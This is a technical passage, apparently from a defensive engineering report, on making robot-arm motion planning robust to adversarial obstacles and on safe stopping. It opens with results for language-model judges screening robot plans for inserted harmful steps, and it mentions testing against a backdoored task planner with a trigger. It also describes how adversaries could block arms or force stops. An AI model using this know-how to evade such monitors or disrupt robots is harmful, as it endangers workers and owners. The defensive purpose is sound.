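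The test used 91 harmful behaviours inserted into ordinary household plans, sometimes with many harmless steps in between. Precision is the share of flagged plans that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful plans that the judge flags. The table gives both, in percent, for three of the six judges.

| Judge | Whole plan at once, precision / recall | Step by step, precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
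| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2 / 94.0 | 80.7 / 92.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3 / 85.5 | 75.4 / 85.6 |
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9 / 95.5 | 68.9 / 94.6 |

With the step-by-step method, these judges caught no more harmful plans and raised many more false alarms, flagging harmless actions such as walking towards a bin or throwing away clean towels. The method helped the other three judges, Llama 3.3, Mixtral and Phi-4, which had caught only 51 to 79 percent of harmful plans when they read the whole plan at once. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so an owner should repeat the comparison with a current model before choosing a method.

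False alarms would make up a much larger share of all alarms in a real cell, where harmful plans are rare. If one plan in 1,000 were harmful, and the judge flagged 95 percent of harmful plans and 5 percent of harmless ones, fewer than 2 percent of its alarms would be real. If each alarm stopped the robot until somebody checked it, the defence would cause frequent downtime.

Altaweel and colleagues tested PROTEA on plans they had altered themselves, not on plans from a backdoored planner. To test that case, an assessor could train a backdoored copy of the cell's own task planner in simulation, using a made-up trigger and a harmless target action, and count how many of the resulting plans the judge catches.

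## Making planning harder to block

An engineer whose robot arm fails an obstacle test can start by changing software settings, which takes little effort, before altering the task, the robot, the cell or the planning method. Of the defences below, only a heavier penalty for closeness to obstacles appears to have a published test against an obstacle attack, which Vemprala and Kapoor ran on simulated drones. The others are supported by arithmetic, by results in ordinary clutter, or by tests against other kinds of attack.

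### Running several planners at once

With three chosen boxes in the first of Tang and colleagues' scenes, a single five-second attempt succeeded 31.8 percent of the time with RRT, 38.6 percent with PRM\* and 22.4 percent with BKPIECE. Suppose the engineer runs all three in parallel and takes the first path that any of them finds. If they fail independently, the chance of getting a path is

$$1 - (1-0.318)(1-0.386)(1-0.224) \approx 0.675.$$

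The arm would then move about two-thirds of the time without waiting any longer, but it would need two extra processor cores. Mixing planners may not be the best use of those cores. The table compares the mixture with three copies of one planner, each using different random numbers. The percentages are calculated from Tang and colleagues' results with three boxes, assuming the planners fail independently.

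| Scene | One of each | Three RRT | Three PRM\* | Three BKPIECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.5 | 68.3 | 76.9 | 53.3 |
| 2 | 89.9 | 93.2 | 94.0 | 75.0 |
| 3 | 91.8 | 95.7 | 85.4 | 91.0 |

If failures are independent, a mixture of planners can't outperform three copies of the best planner for that scene. A mixture helps when the engineer doesn't know which planner is best, or when the planners tend to fail on different layouts. Tang and colleagues don't report which layouts each planner failed on, so the engineer has to measure this in the cell.

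*PrismPlan* (Wu, Liu and Wang, 2026) can help in choosing which planners to combine. It compared six planners on 1,800 problems without an adversary, allowing two seconds for each. On a seven-joint arm, a sampling-based planner solved 98 percent. A planner that searches a grid of small movements came within four percentage points of that and typically took a quarter to a third of the time. The optimisation-based planners did much worse when they had to start without a good initial path. A sensible pair would therefore be a fast grid search with a sampling-based planner as backup.

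### Why backups can fail together

With five chosen boxes, all three planners scored zero, so the same calculation gives $1 - 1 \times 1 \times 1 = 0$ and the extra planners add nothing. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several supposedly independent backups at once. The planners search in different ways, but each needs a collision-free route through the same scene. The boxes either blocked every route or left one that none of the planners could find in five seconds.

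Let $c$ be the share of layouts in which a common cause stops every planner, and let $p_i$ be the success rate of planner $i$ in the others. If the planners fail independently in those other layouts, the chance that all of them fail is

$$c + (1-c)\prod_i (1-p_i).$$

Adding planners shrinks the second term but leaves $c$ unchanged. If $c$ is 20 percent, even 100 planners will fail in a fifth of the layouts.

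Shared software can also make several planners fail at once. All six planners in *PrismPlan* use the same code to check for collisions. This makes the comparison fair, but in a robot cell, an error in that code could stop all six. A backup planner with its own collision checker would avoid this problem, but a phantom object in a shared scene model would still block both planners.

The engineer can test how independent the planners are by running all of them many times on the same saved layout. In the first scene, all three would fail in about 32 percent of rounds if they were independent. If all three fail in 60 percent, they share a cause of failure that adding planners won't fix.

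### Choosing when to restart

A randomised planner can make an unlucky choice early in its search and take a very long time to recover. *Faster Sampling-Based Motion Planning via Restarts* (Amato, Ashur and Har-Peled, 2025) gives an example of a planner that finishes within a second 1 percent of the time and otherwise runs practically forever. Running 64 copies in parallel still fails about 52 percent of the time. Restarting a single copy every second finds a path after 100 seconds on average.

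The best restart time depends on the problem, and the engineer rarely knows it in advance. Short attempts waste little time on unlucky searches, but they may all end before the planner can reach a narrow passage. A schedule from earlier work by Luby and colleagues mixes short and long attempts:

$$1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, \dots$$

The numbers are multiples of a basic time unit. With a unit of one second, the first seven attempts take 12 seconds in total and include one four-second search. The schedule's expected time is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible restart schedule's.

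Amato and colleagues tested this schedule and several new ones on motion planning benchmarks. On some tasks, plain parallel copies never found a path in time, while the new schedules found one in most runs. On easier tasks, the schedules were four to eight times faster than parallel copies. They didn't help when the planner's running time varied little. The benchmarks involved no adversary, so we can only infer that the schedules would help against boxes chosen by one. The cell also needs a limit on total planning time, in case no path exists.

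### Giving the arm more ways to do the job

The easiest way to deal with blocked routes is to accept more final postures for the same job. *Many-RRT* (2026) searches in parallel for paths to several joint postures that give the same hand pose. Across several arms and environments, it succeeded at least as often as the planners it was compared with. Allowing more grasps or a wider range of hand positions gives the planner further options. This takes engineering work, because someone has to check that the gripper holds the part securely in each new grasp and that the next step still works.

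An arm that can reach its goal in more postures does not necessarily have more routes to it. Tang and colleagues' simulated arm had seven joints and could finish anywhere in a goal region, yet five boxes stopped it. Two grasps from the same side may require the forearm to pass through the same gap, in which case the same boxes would block both.

A second side to approach from is more useful if the two routes share little space. If blocking each route takes five boxes and no box can help block both, the adversary needs ten. But every route starts from the same shoulder, so a box near the base may block several of them. The engineer can test this by running the attack on each approach separately and then on both together. If five boxes still stop the arm when both approaches are available, the second approach isn't an independent backup.

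A movable base could take the arm around the obstruction, but it makes planning harder. *MoMa-NMP* (2026) compared planners for arms on mobile bases, allowing 12 seconds per problem. RRT-Connect, the most successful, solved 48.9 percent, and cuRobo solved 28.4 percent. Some of the unsolved problems may have been impossible. *MoMa-NMP* still used cuRobo to generate training data because it produced 1.86 times as many valid paths per second. For a blocked cell, solving the current problem matters more than producing many paths per second. A rail with a few fixed stops may be better than a freely moving base, since the software can plan from each stop using only the arm's own joints.

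The same choice arises with a second arm. Planning for two seven-joint arms together means searching a 14-dimensional space. In *PrismPlan*, sampling still solved about 90 percent of the feasible problems of this kind, but no grid-search or optimisation-based planner solved more than a third. *Embodying Multi-Hand Manipulation Policies by Searching the Assignment and Null Spaces* (2026) instead plans for individual arms and chooses which arm does which part of the job. Across 450 problems with a five-second limit, its planners succeeded more often than every method they were compared with. The best of them averaged 150 milliseconds with two arms.

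If the second arm is only a backup, the software can plan for it alone, treating the parked first arm as an obstacle. The two arms may also depend on the same camera, table and parts tray, so an adversary who blocks the tray could stop both. None of these studies tests a second arm or a movable base against obstacles chosen by an adversary.

### Removing the obstruction

If a robot cell normally looks the same, its software can store a reference model of it. When planning fails, the software compares the current scene with the reference and lists anything new. Five boxes in mid-air would stand out, even small ones. This works less well where people constantly move trays and parts, because the list fills with harmless changes. Checking a new object against other sensors can show whether it is probably real before anyone acts on it.

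The arm can sometimes push or lift the object away, but it needs a clear path to the object, and the object must be loose, unlike the rigidly mounted boxes in Tang and colleagues' real test. Pushing an unknown object can also break it or knock it into a worse position. Liu and Brandão's software, described earlier, calculates how objects would have to move for planning to succeed, so it could identify which one the arm or a worker should move first.

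Calling a person is slower but handles more cases. A worker can remove a bracket, recognise that an object is fragile, or notice that an obstacle on the screen isn't on the bench. A missing obstacle is strong evidence of a sensor fault or an attack, so the worker should report it, not just clear the map. The arm must be unable to restart while the worker is within reach. A five-minute call once a week loses little output, but an adversary who can trigger one every ten minutes halves the cell's working time.

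### Laying out the cell

In a good layout, most routes do not pass through the same few positions. In the mobile-robot tests in *Exploring Adversarial Obstacle Attacks in Search-based Path Planning for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, a false obstacle caused a much longer delay in a tunnel than where other routes were available. In the simulated warehouse, the attack software tended to target narrow pathways and corners, so engineers should look at those places first.

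The aim can be written as a worst-case problem. If $L$ is a layout, $C$ a set of boxes the adversary could add, and $S(L, C)$ the resulting planning success rate, the engineer wants

$$\max_L \min_C S(L, C).$$

Nobody can check every set of boxes, so engineers have to estimate the minimum with an attack search. Tang and colleagues' method takes about 20 minutes to build its heatmap. At that speed, an engineer could compare ten layouts in about three and a half hours, plus the time for the planning attempts.

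A layout that tolerates ordinary clutter well may withstand an attack little better than other layouts. In Tang and colleagues' first scene, it took an average of 50.8 random boxes to reduce RRT's success rate to zero. In their third scene, it took 91.1, or 79 percent more. With boxes chosen by an attack, the numbers were 4.1 and 4.9, an increase of only 20 percent.

Layouts can also differ in ways that the number of boxes needed to stop the arm completely doesn't show. RRT's success rate fell to 60 percent with 1.9 chosen boxes in the first scene, 2.8 in the second and 3.4 in the third. An engineer who can use retries should prefer a layout whose success rate falls slowly, because retries recover many failures when the success rate is 60 percent but none when it is zero.

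As the two-joint example showed, a post close to the arm's shoulder can cut off routes that the same post further out would leave open. Keeping the area around the shoulder clear, and making it hard for passers-by to put anything there, should therefore protect more routes than clearing the same amount of space further out. A guard can help keep objects out, but it also takes up space, so the engineer should add it to the model and repeat the test. Nobody seems to have published a test of an attack on an arm before and after a change to the cell layout.

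### Planning for uncertain obstacles

Robust planning methods allow for errors in the robot's motion or its scene model. Chance-constrained planning accepts a path only if the probability of a collision stays below a chosen limit $\Delta$:

$$\Pr\big(R(q(t)) \cap O \neq \emptyset \ \text{ for some } t\big) \le \Delta.$$

Here $R(q(t))$ is the space the arm fills at time $t$, and $O$ is the uncertain space that the obstacles fill. Worst-case planning uses no probabilities. It takes a set $U$ of possible errors and requires the path to be clear for all of them:

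$$R(q(t)) \cap O(u) = \emptyset \quad \text{for every } t \text{ and every } u \in U.$$

*Provably Safe Trajectory Generation for Manipulators Under Motion and Environmental Uncertainties* (Meng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a chance-constrained planner for robot arms. A neural network, trained in simulation, predicts how the arm will move when its joints don't follow commands exactly. The planner simulates many possible movements, combines the best ones, and checks the collision risk of the next step before the arm takes it. If the check fails, the planner tries again.

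In 100 simulated runs on a seven-joint arm, the method succeeded 94 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for the planner it builds on. That difference could be due to chance. The method also reached the goal in 35 seconds instead of 47, along a path about half as long. With two other weightings of position and orientation, its success rate fell to 11 and 8 percent, compared with 79 and 71 percent for the older planner.

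A six-joint UR5e arm then tied steel bars that a worker was holding, with a risk limit of 10 percent. In tests before the physical experiment, the method succeeded in nine of ten trials at each noise level, and Meng and colleagues show a successful run on the real arm. The method replans six times a second. It must be set up with an example path for each pair of start and goal and an equation for the shape of each obstacle, so it would not easily handle a new box on the bench.

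Its guarantee is also narrower than the title suggests. In simulation, the risk check covered only the last three parts of the arm, and in the bar-tying task it covered only the tool and the worker's arms. The condition limits the risk at each point of the arm separately, not for the arm as a whole. Suppose an object is equally likely to be in any of ten adjacent places. Each place has a 10 percent chance of containing it, but a link that stretches across all ten will certainly hit it.

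### Why a bound on random error does not stop an attack

A chance constraint is only as reliable as the probabilities it uses. Meng and colleagues assume that the engineer knows how each obstacle's size or position varies. An adversary chooses positions deliberately rather than drawing them from that distribution, so five boxes it places can stop a planner that copes with five placed at random.

Both methods also limit only collisions, so the planner can still fail to find a path. Even if the camera measures an adversary's box perfectly, leaving no uncertainty for the planner to allow for, the box can still block the arm. Adding every possible box position to the set $U$ doesn't solve this, because an adversary can put a box on any fixed path, so the planner would reject every path.

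Larger safety margins can make blocking easier. Suppose the distance between the arm and an obstacle averages $m$, with a standard deviation of $s$. For any distribution, Cantelli's inequality, which Meng and colleagues' method relies on, gives

$$\Pr(\text{collision}) \le \frac{s^2}{s^2 + m^2}.$$

If $s$ is 5 millimetres, a 10 percent limit requires an average distance of 1.5 centimetres, and a 1 percent limit requires about 5 centimetres. At the 1 percent limit, a link 10 centimetres thick needs a gap of almost 20 centimetres, and the barrier that five of Tang and colleagues' cubes can form grows from about 65 to about 105 centimetres. If the engineer knows that the errors follow a bell curve, 1.2 centimetres is enough for the 1 percent limit, so measuring the errors properly can reopen routes without increasing the risk.

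Worst-case margins can be larger still. Covic and Lacevic assume that obstacles can move in any direction at up to a set speed. If that speed is one metre a second, an obstacle could be anywhere within half a metre of its last position after half a second, so the arm must avoid a region more than a metre across for a five-centimetre cube. In return, their method guarantees under certain conditions that the arm can stop safely, but not that it will reach its goal.

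A soft penalty avoids some of this drawback because it discourages tight passages without forbidding them. Vemprala and Kapoor's heavier collision penalty raised success to about half under attack and to at least 99 percent without an adversary. Collisions with the adversary itself rose from at most 3 percent to between 2 and 8 percent. Vemprala and Kapoor warn that a planner tuned this way usually needs more optimisation steps, so it may need a longer time limit. They also suggest that planners that choose from ready-made movements or use a neural network could resist the attack better, but they didn't test either.

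The result may not carry over to arms. The drones mostly failed by hitting obstacles in the map, while a blocked arm usually fails because the planner returns no path. A heavier penalty could help an optimisation-based arm planner find a cleaner route around fixed boxes, but it can't help if no route exists.

### Planning around obstacles that may be false

*Path Planning under Malicious Injections and Removals of Perceived Obstacles* (Banfi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) accounts for attacks by giving each group of obstacles a probability of being real. If two equally trusted sensors disagree about an object, for example, the software can give it a probability of 50 percent, assuming that at least one sensor is sound. The planner then looks for a path whose total collision probability stays below a limit.

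Allowing a limited probability of collision can free a robot surrounded by false obstacles. In one test map, two obstacles blocked every route. One had an 85 percent chance of being real, and the other had a 15 percent chance. A planner that treated both as real would find no path. With the collision probability limited to 25 percent, an RRT planner found a path through the less likely obstacle in 85 percent of 200 runs.

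The path still has a 15 percent chance of hitting something. That risk might be acceptable for a slow mobile robot with a soft bumper, but not for an arm beside a worker. An adversary who knows how the software assigns probabilities to obstacles can also try to make a false obstacle look certain or a real one look doubtful. When the probability of an obstacle is low, it is safer for an arm to look again before moving.

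Banfi and colleagues prove that even a simplified version of the problem on a grid is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. Their software took between about 20 and 115 seconds on average, depending on the map and the planner, and they say it is too slow for real-time use. They tested it on a simulated mobile robot in two dimensions, using possible false obstacles they had set in advance rather than ones optimised by an attacker.

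### Training a policy against attacks

The owner of a learned policy can train it on difficult cases. Adversarial training alternates between an attacker that looks for harmful disturbances and a policy that learns to cope with them. In simplified form, it solves

$$\max_\theta \ \min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} J(\theta, \delta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's learned numbers, $\delta$ for the disturbance, $\epsilon$ for the largest disturbance allowed, and $J$ for how well the robot does its task.

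Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, applied this to walking and whole-body movement on a Unitree G1 humanoid. Their attacker makes small changes to the policy's measurements and commands. They identify two ways such training can go wrong. An attacker that disturbs every step makes the policy constantly cautious instead of fixing its weak points. If the attacker stops improving, the policy ends up well prepared only for that attacker. Their method therefore penalizes the attacker for each disturbance, so that it learns to act only at critical moments, and rewards it separately for making the robot fail. They report that the robot coped better with difficult terrain and fast movements.

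Training against small sensor and command errors is unlikely to prepare a policy for a box across its path, because the box changes which movements are possible. Making a policy more robust can also make it less accurate. *Exploring Adversarial Obstacle Attacks* summarises work by Lechner and colleagues, who found that adversarial training could introduce new errors into a robot's behaviour. A later study by the same group reduced the gap between robustness and accuracy with newer training methods.

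The closest test for arms is Lu and colleagues' retraining against camera interference, described earlier, but it involved no placed obstacles. Better training might still help against boxes, since OpenVLA may have failed at some tasks that were possible, but it can't help when a task has no path.

To try this, an owner could generate scenes with boxes chosen by an attack method, keep those that a classical planner can solve, and train the policy on the planner's paths. The training set should also include some scenes with no path, where the correct response is to stop and report failure. After training, the owner should compare the new policy with the old one, both in scenes with new boxes chosen by a different attack method and in uncluttered scenes. Without these tests, the owner could miss that the policy may have learned only to avoid the boxes it saw in training, or to stop whenever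 it sees a box.

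## Stopping safely when planning fails

Even a well-defended motion planner will sometimes find no path, or find one too late. In a well-designed cell, the only consequence is lost production, because the arm can stop safely without the planner. The arm needs the same protection when planning succeeds, since the planner may have used a false map.

A safe stop brings the robot to a state that engineers have verified to be harmless. Often the arm stops where it is, but an arm holding a hot casting may need to put it down first. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics* requires every robot cell to have a protective stop and an independent emergency stop. Typically, a sensor triggers the protective stop and a person triggers the emergency stop.

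### Three kinds of stop

The standard IEC 60204-1 defines three stop categories, which differ in when the motors lose power.

| Category | How the arm stops | Motor power afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once, and brakes halt the joints | Off |
| 1 | The motors slow the arm to a halt, then power goes off | Off |
| 2 | The motors slow the arm to a halt | On |

The arm maker Universal Robots uses category 0 stops when the arm exceeds a safety limit or the system detects a fault, and category 1 for emergency stops. Its *Glossary* warns that the arm can leave its programmed path in a category 0 stop, because each joint brakes as fast as it can. In a narrow passage between boxes, the arm could then hit one of them. The company's arms stay on the path in a category 1 stop. Rainbow Robotics' *Stop Category* describes category 1 as slowing all joints as hard as possible, which may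 not keep the arm on its path. Engineers should therefore measure how their own arm behaves.

Rainbow Robotics also warns that category 0 stops can wear the joint brakes, and advises using them only when there is no alternative. An adversary who could trigger them repeatedly might shorten the arm's life and make its later stops longer.

A category 2 stop usually suits a planning failure, which is not an emergency in itself. The motors stay powered, so they can keep supporting a load, and the arm can continue when the planner finds a path. But a powered arm also needs a separate safeguard against unintended restarts.

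### How much room a stop needs

Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the arm when a person comes too close. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives the formula for the minimum distance from the technical specification ISO/TS 15066:

$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.$$

$S_h$ is the distance the person covers before the arm stops. $S_r$ is how far the arm moves before it starts to brake, and $S_s$ is how far it moves while braking. $C$ allows for a person reaching into the monitored area before the sensor detects them, and the last two terms allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

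*LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* rewrites the first three terms using speeds and times. If the arm approaches at speed $v_r$, the person approaches at $v_h$, the system takes time $t_r$ to react, and the arm takes time $t_s$ to brake, then

$$S_p = (v_r + v_h)\,t_r + \left(\tfrac{v_r}{2} + v_h\right)t_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.$$

Suppose the arm's hand moves at 0.8 metres a second and the person at 2 metres a second, which Motion and Mechatronics lists among the approach speeds in the related standard ISO 13855:2024. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, the arm brakes in 0.3 seconds, and the remaining terms add up to 15 centimetres. The required distance is then

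$$2.8 \times 0.1 + 2.4 \times 0.3 + 0.15 = 1.15 \text{ metres}.$$

The person's movement accounts for 80 centimetres of this and the arm's own movement for only 20. Slowing the arm still helps a lot because it also shortens the braking time. At 0.25 metres a second, with the same deceleration, the required distance falls to about 57 centimetres.

The times in the formula must be worst-case values. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* explains that this includes the longest time the software can take and the effects of hardware faults. In the example, another tenth of a second of reaction time adds 28 centimetres. The paper's framework omits the braking distance $S_s$ because it is designed to slow the arm before a stop becomes necessary. For an arm that does have to stop, omitting $S_s$ would make the separation distance in the example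 12 centimetres too short.

The formula also assumes that people never move faster than the chosen speed. *Perceived safety in human–cobot interaction for fixed-path and real-time motion planning algorithms* explains that, under this assumption, the robot can always halt before a person reaches it. Someone who runs or falls towards the arm may exceed that speed and reach the arm while it is still moving.

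The distance applies to every moving part, including anything the arm is carrying. *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* calculates, for each point of the trajectory, the volume that the arm, tool and held part could sweep through if the arm had to stop there. A gripper holding a long pipe can therefore require a much larger distance than an empty one.

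An adversary could also exploit separation monitoring to stop the arm, using a coat on a stand or a false sensor reading to pass for a person. At the higher speed, a false detection anywhere within roughly 4 square metres of floor around the hand would stop the arm, compared with about 1 square metre at the lower speed. Slowing the arm therefore makes it harder to stop by deception but lengthens each cycle.

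### Accepting only motions that can end in a stop

Fail-safe planning applies the same idea to the arm's path. The arm moves in short segments, and the software always keeps a verified stop ready for the end of the current one:

1. Start from a standstill that is known to be safe.
2. While the arm is standing still or following its current segment, plan the next segment from the point where the current one ends.
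3. Add a braking movement to the end of the proposed segment.
4. Check both the segment and the braking movement for collisions, allowing for errors in the arm's motion and for anything that may move.
5. If the check succeeds in time, accept the segment and store its stop. Otherwise, carry out the stop already stored for the current segment.

Suppose the hand moves at 0.8 metres a second and each segment lasts 0.2 seconds. The hand covers 16 centimetres during the segment and another 12 while braking, so the software has to check about 28 centimetres of movement before accepting the segment. If the planner then crashes, times out or returns a path through a box, the arm finishes the segment and brakes along the 12 centimetres already checked.

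Refusing a new command preserves safety only if the robot can stop safely from its current state, as Zheng, Zhang and Liu (2026) point out in *Planning to Stop*. A fast-moving arm two centimetres from a fixture may be unable to stop before hitting it, so the software has to reject the motion segment that would bring the arm into such a state.

Engineers can protect a robot that runs a learned policy in a similar way. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues, 2026) describes model predictive shielding. Before the robot carries out a command from the policy, the software predicts the state the command would lead to, then simulates a simple backup controller from there. If the backup reaches a known safe state, such as a standstill, without breaking any limits, the robot carries out the command. Otherwise the backup takes over for that step, and the check repeats. As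 long as the simulation is accurate, the robot stays safe however bad the learned policy is.

Simulating far enough ahead for a shield to work can take too long for real-time control, and a policy that ignores safety may trigger the backup constantly. For example, a shield could stop the vision-language-action models in Tang and colleagues' tests from drifting into the boxes, but it wouldn't help them finish the task.

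Requiring every plan to end at rest can also slow the arm. At the braking rate in the example, a controller that plans only 0.15 seconds ahead cannot exceed 0.4 metres a second, because it could not stop from a higher speed within its plan. Lunardi and colleagues try to avoid this by using a neural network to learn a larger set of states from which the robot can stay safe. In simulations of a six-joint arm, their controllers broke fewer limits than earlier methods. Their guarantee holds only if the robot can in fact stay safe from every state in the learned set, which is hard to verify.

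### What the guarantee assumes

A verified stop is only as reliable as the model used to verify it. Zheng and colleagues developed their method for robots that drive on a floor, but most of the six assumptions they list also apply to arms. The table lists the assumptions, adapted for arms, and how an adversary might break each one.

| Assumption | How an adversary could break it | How the owner could check it |
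|---|---|---|
| The scene model covers every real object until the arm has stopped | Hide an object, delete it from the map, or add one after the last picture | Compare the map with measured objects in known places |
| Nothing moves faster than the set limit | Throw or push something into the path | Measure how fast people and equipment move in the cell |
| The arm and its load have the expected shape | Supply a longer part | Measure the part after picking it up |
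| The arm follows its path and brakes as expected | Add weight, cause brake wear or alter the calibration | Measure stopping distances with the heaviest load |
| The check finishes in time | Overload the computer or the object detector | Delay the check and confirm that the stored stop begins |
| The checking software is correct and unaltered | Change a safety setting | Compare the settings with an approved copy |

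In its technical manual, the US workplace safety agency OSHA recommends that owners repeat some of these checks throughout a robot's life, periodically testing stopping performance and reviewing the safety distances. It also suggests monitoring checksums, short codes calculated from the safety settings, because a change in the code quickly reveals that a setting has changed.

A box that the camera detects correctly breaks none of these assumptions. It may block the arm, but the arm stops before hitting it. With fail-safe planning, most attacks that use visible boxes therefore only reduce production, while attacks that hide objects or alter the map can still cause a collision.

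The guarantee may still allow contact, even when every assumption holds. *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human–Robot Interaction* (2026) describes passive motion safety, meaning the robot is at rest if a collision happens. A person can still walk into the stationary arm and get hurt on a sharp tool.

### A controller that acts only when it has a guarantee

Narendra, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *CSymPlan*, test a controller that moves a Franka arm only when it can guarantee the result. It divides the possible positions and speeds of the hand into small cells, then works backwards from the goal. If $G$ is the set of goal cells and $H$ the number of steps allowed, it starts with $W_H = G$ and calculates

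$$W_i = G \cup \{\, x \in X_{\text{safe}} : F(x,u) \subseteq W_{i+1} \text{ for some command } u \,\}.$$

Here $X_{\text{safe}}$ is the set of safe cells, and $F(x,u)$ contains every cell the hand could reach from $x$ under command $u$, given limited errors in sensing and motion. A cell joins the set only if a single command works for all of those errors. If the hand's current cell is not in $W_0$, the arm holds its last approved position, requests a new plan or stops.

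They compared the controller with five others in simulated shelves, mazes and scenes with moving obstacles. The table shows the percentage of trials with each outcome for four of the six controllers.

| Method | Reached the goal | Safety violation | Stopped or timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSymPlan | 94 | 0 | 6 |
| Filter based on a control barrier function | 83 | 1.3 | 15.7 |
| Learned controller | 86 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
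| RRT-Connect with a tracking controller | 74 | 9.3 | 16.7 |

Violations include entering the safety margin around an obstacle or exceeding a limit, so not every violation was a collision. CSymPlan had no violations in 150 trials, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2 percent. On the real arm, it reached the goal in 27 of 30 trials and stopped in the other three, again without a violation.

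CSymPlan also stopped less often than the filter, so a stronger guarantee doesn't always mean more downtime. The filter changes unsafe commands one moment at a time and can get stuck in a maze. CSymPlan avoided some of these dead ends by looking further ahead.

The guarantee covers only the hand, so the elbow could hit something while the hand stays on a safe path. It also does not cover a change that makes the obstacle map wrong before the next approved plan arrives. On the real arm, the map was on average 78 milliseconds old when the controller requested a plan, and calculating the plan took another 153 milliseconds. An obstacle moving at one metre a second would travel about 23 centimetres in those 231 milliseconds.

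It also doesn't cover what happens when the controller finds no approved command. The stops in these trials caused no violations, but Narendra and colleagues had not proved in advance that stopping would be safe. An arm that holds its position could still be in the path of a moving obstacle. This makes the method weaker than full fail-safe planning, which verifies the stop before the arm needs it.

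These trials suggest how an attack could work, although none of them used obstacles chosen by an adversary. One of the three stops on the real arm happened because a map update left the controller with no approved command, and a false obstacle could have the same effect. A second version of CSymPlan calculates its commands in advance and succeeded in every simulated trial, but preparing one scene took 290 seconds, and moving a single obstacle invalidates the calculated commands.

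### When a check rejects good paths

A safety check can also be applied to the whole arm after planning. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LARC*, address a weakness of ordinary collision checks, which test separate postures along a path and can miss a collision between them. LARC instead surrounds each link with a volume large enough to contain all its movement during a time interval. It takes the link's position at the middle of the interval and expands it by

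$$b = h \sum_j a_j \omega_j,$$

where $h$ is half the length of the interval, $\omega_j$ is the highest speed of joint $j$ during it, and $a_j$ is the greatest distance from that joint's axis to any point on the link. If the expanded link stays more than one centimetre from every obstacle, the interval passes. If not, LARC splits the interval in half and tries again, up to nine times.

Suppose one joint turns at 1 radian a second and the far end of the link is 0.7 metres from its axis. For a one-second interval, the link expands by 35 centimetres in every direction. After five splits it expands by about 1.1 centimetres, so LARC can approve much tighter movements.

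The simulation used 160 trajectories of a six-joint arm. RRT-Connect planned half of them, and the other half went directly from start to goal without avoiding obstacles. A separate check of about 158,000 postures found collisions in 21 of the direct trajectories. LARC approved none of these, but it also rejected 27 of the 139 trajectories in which the check found no collision, including 22 of the 80 planned by RRT-Connect.

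| Scene | Trajectories without a detected collision | Rejected by LARC |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 40 | 0 |
| Easy window | 35 | 6 |
| Medium window | 32 | 12 |
| Easy shelf | 32 | 9 |

Some of these rejections may be correct, because the separate check looked only for contact, while LARC requires a centimetre of clearance. Others are false alarms, because LARC represents the links with simple shapes that are slightly larger than the real links. More splitting can't remove that error.

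An adversary could use any false alarm to halt the robot. Suppose a link is 10 centimetres thick, its model is one centimetre too thick on each side, and the check requires another centimetre of clearance on each side. The check would then reject a path between two boxes 13 centimetres apart, although the real link would fit with three centimetres to spare. An adversary could therefore stop the arm without closing every route, as long as the remaining routes are too tight to pass the check. Tang and colleagues' attack already reduces the clearance of the surviving paths, so the rejection rate under attack could be higher than in LARC's scenes.

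Nearby obstacles also make the check slower. LARC needed one test per trajectory in the open scene and about 190 on average in the medium window. An adversary could therefore make a good path fail by slowing the check until it misses its deadline.

Zheng and colleagues found the same difference between finding a path and approving it in tests with mobile robots. The best of the other planners they tried found routes for 119 of 139 tasks, but only 13 led to an approved motion. Their own planner produced approved motions for 61 tasks within 15 seconds. As part of its method, it uses a failed check to adjust the end of the path, then checks the result again.

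Arm planners could do something similar, since LARC records which parts of a trajectory failed. The owner should also measure the planning success rate after the safety check, with and without boxes chosen by an attack. More paths would pass the check if the required clearance were lower, but the clearance may have to allow for moving obstacles and errors in following the path, because LARC accounts for neither.

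### When standing still is not safe

For some jobs, engineers need to choose an exit state, the condition the robot and its equipment should end up in after an interruption. The right choice depends on what the robot is doing when it is interrupted.

| Situation | Harm from standing still | Possible exit state |
|---|---|---|
| A suction gripper holds a part | The grip weakens and the part falls | Part on a reserved surface, arm clear of it |
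| A torch or glue nozzle is running | Heat or glue builds up in one place | Tool off and withdrawn along the path it came by |
| The arm reaches over a moving conveyor | The next item hits the arm | Conveyor stopped, then arm raised |
| The arm is pinning a person | Locked brakes keep up the pressure | Pressure released, with no further automatic motion |
| A mobile robot is in a doorway | It blocks an escape route | Parked in the nearest clear bay |
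| A legged robot is standing | It falls if the motors lose power | Sitting or lying down, then power off |

The engineer chooses an exit state by working out how long the robot can safely stay still in each phase of the job. Suppose a suction gripper can hold a part for 20 seconds after its air supply fails, and moving the part to a reserved surface takes 4 seconds. The planner then has 16 seconds to find another path, enough for three five-second attempts. If all three fail, the arm has to start moving the part to the reserved surface.

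The arm can't rely on a new plan to stop safely, because planning has just failed. Before the arm picks up the part, the software should verify a path to the reserved surface, and it should keep a verified path available as the arm moves. If the software can't find a path before pickup, the arm should leave the part where it is. An adversary could also block the surface, so the cell needs a sensor to monitor it or a second place to put the part.

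Checking the whole job before the first movement reduces interruptions partway through. Long, Su and colleagues (2026) do this for a Unitree G1 humanoid in *A general-purpose safe manipulator planning framework for diverse environments without retraining*. Even when the manufacturer's software carries out each reach correctly, the sequence as a whole can lead to a collision. The researchers' software checks the sequence against a model of the arm and rejects it if it is unsafe, before the robot moves.

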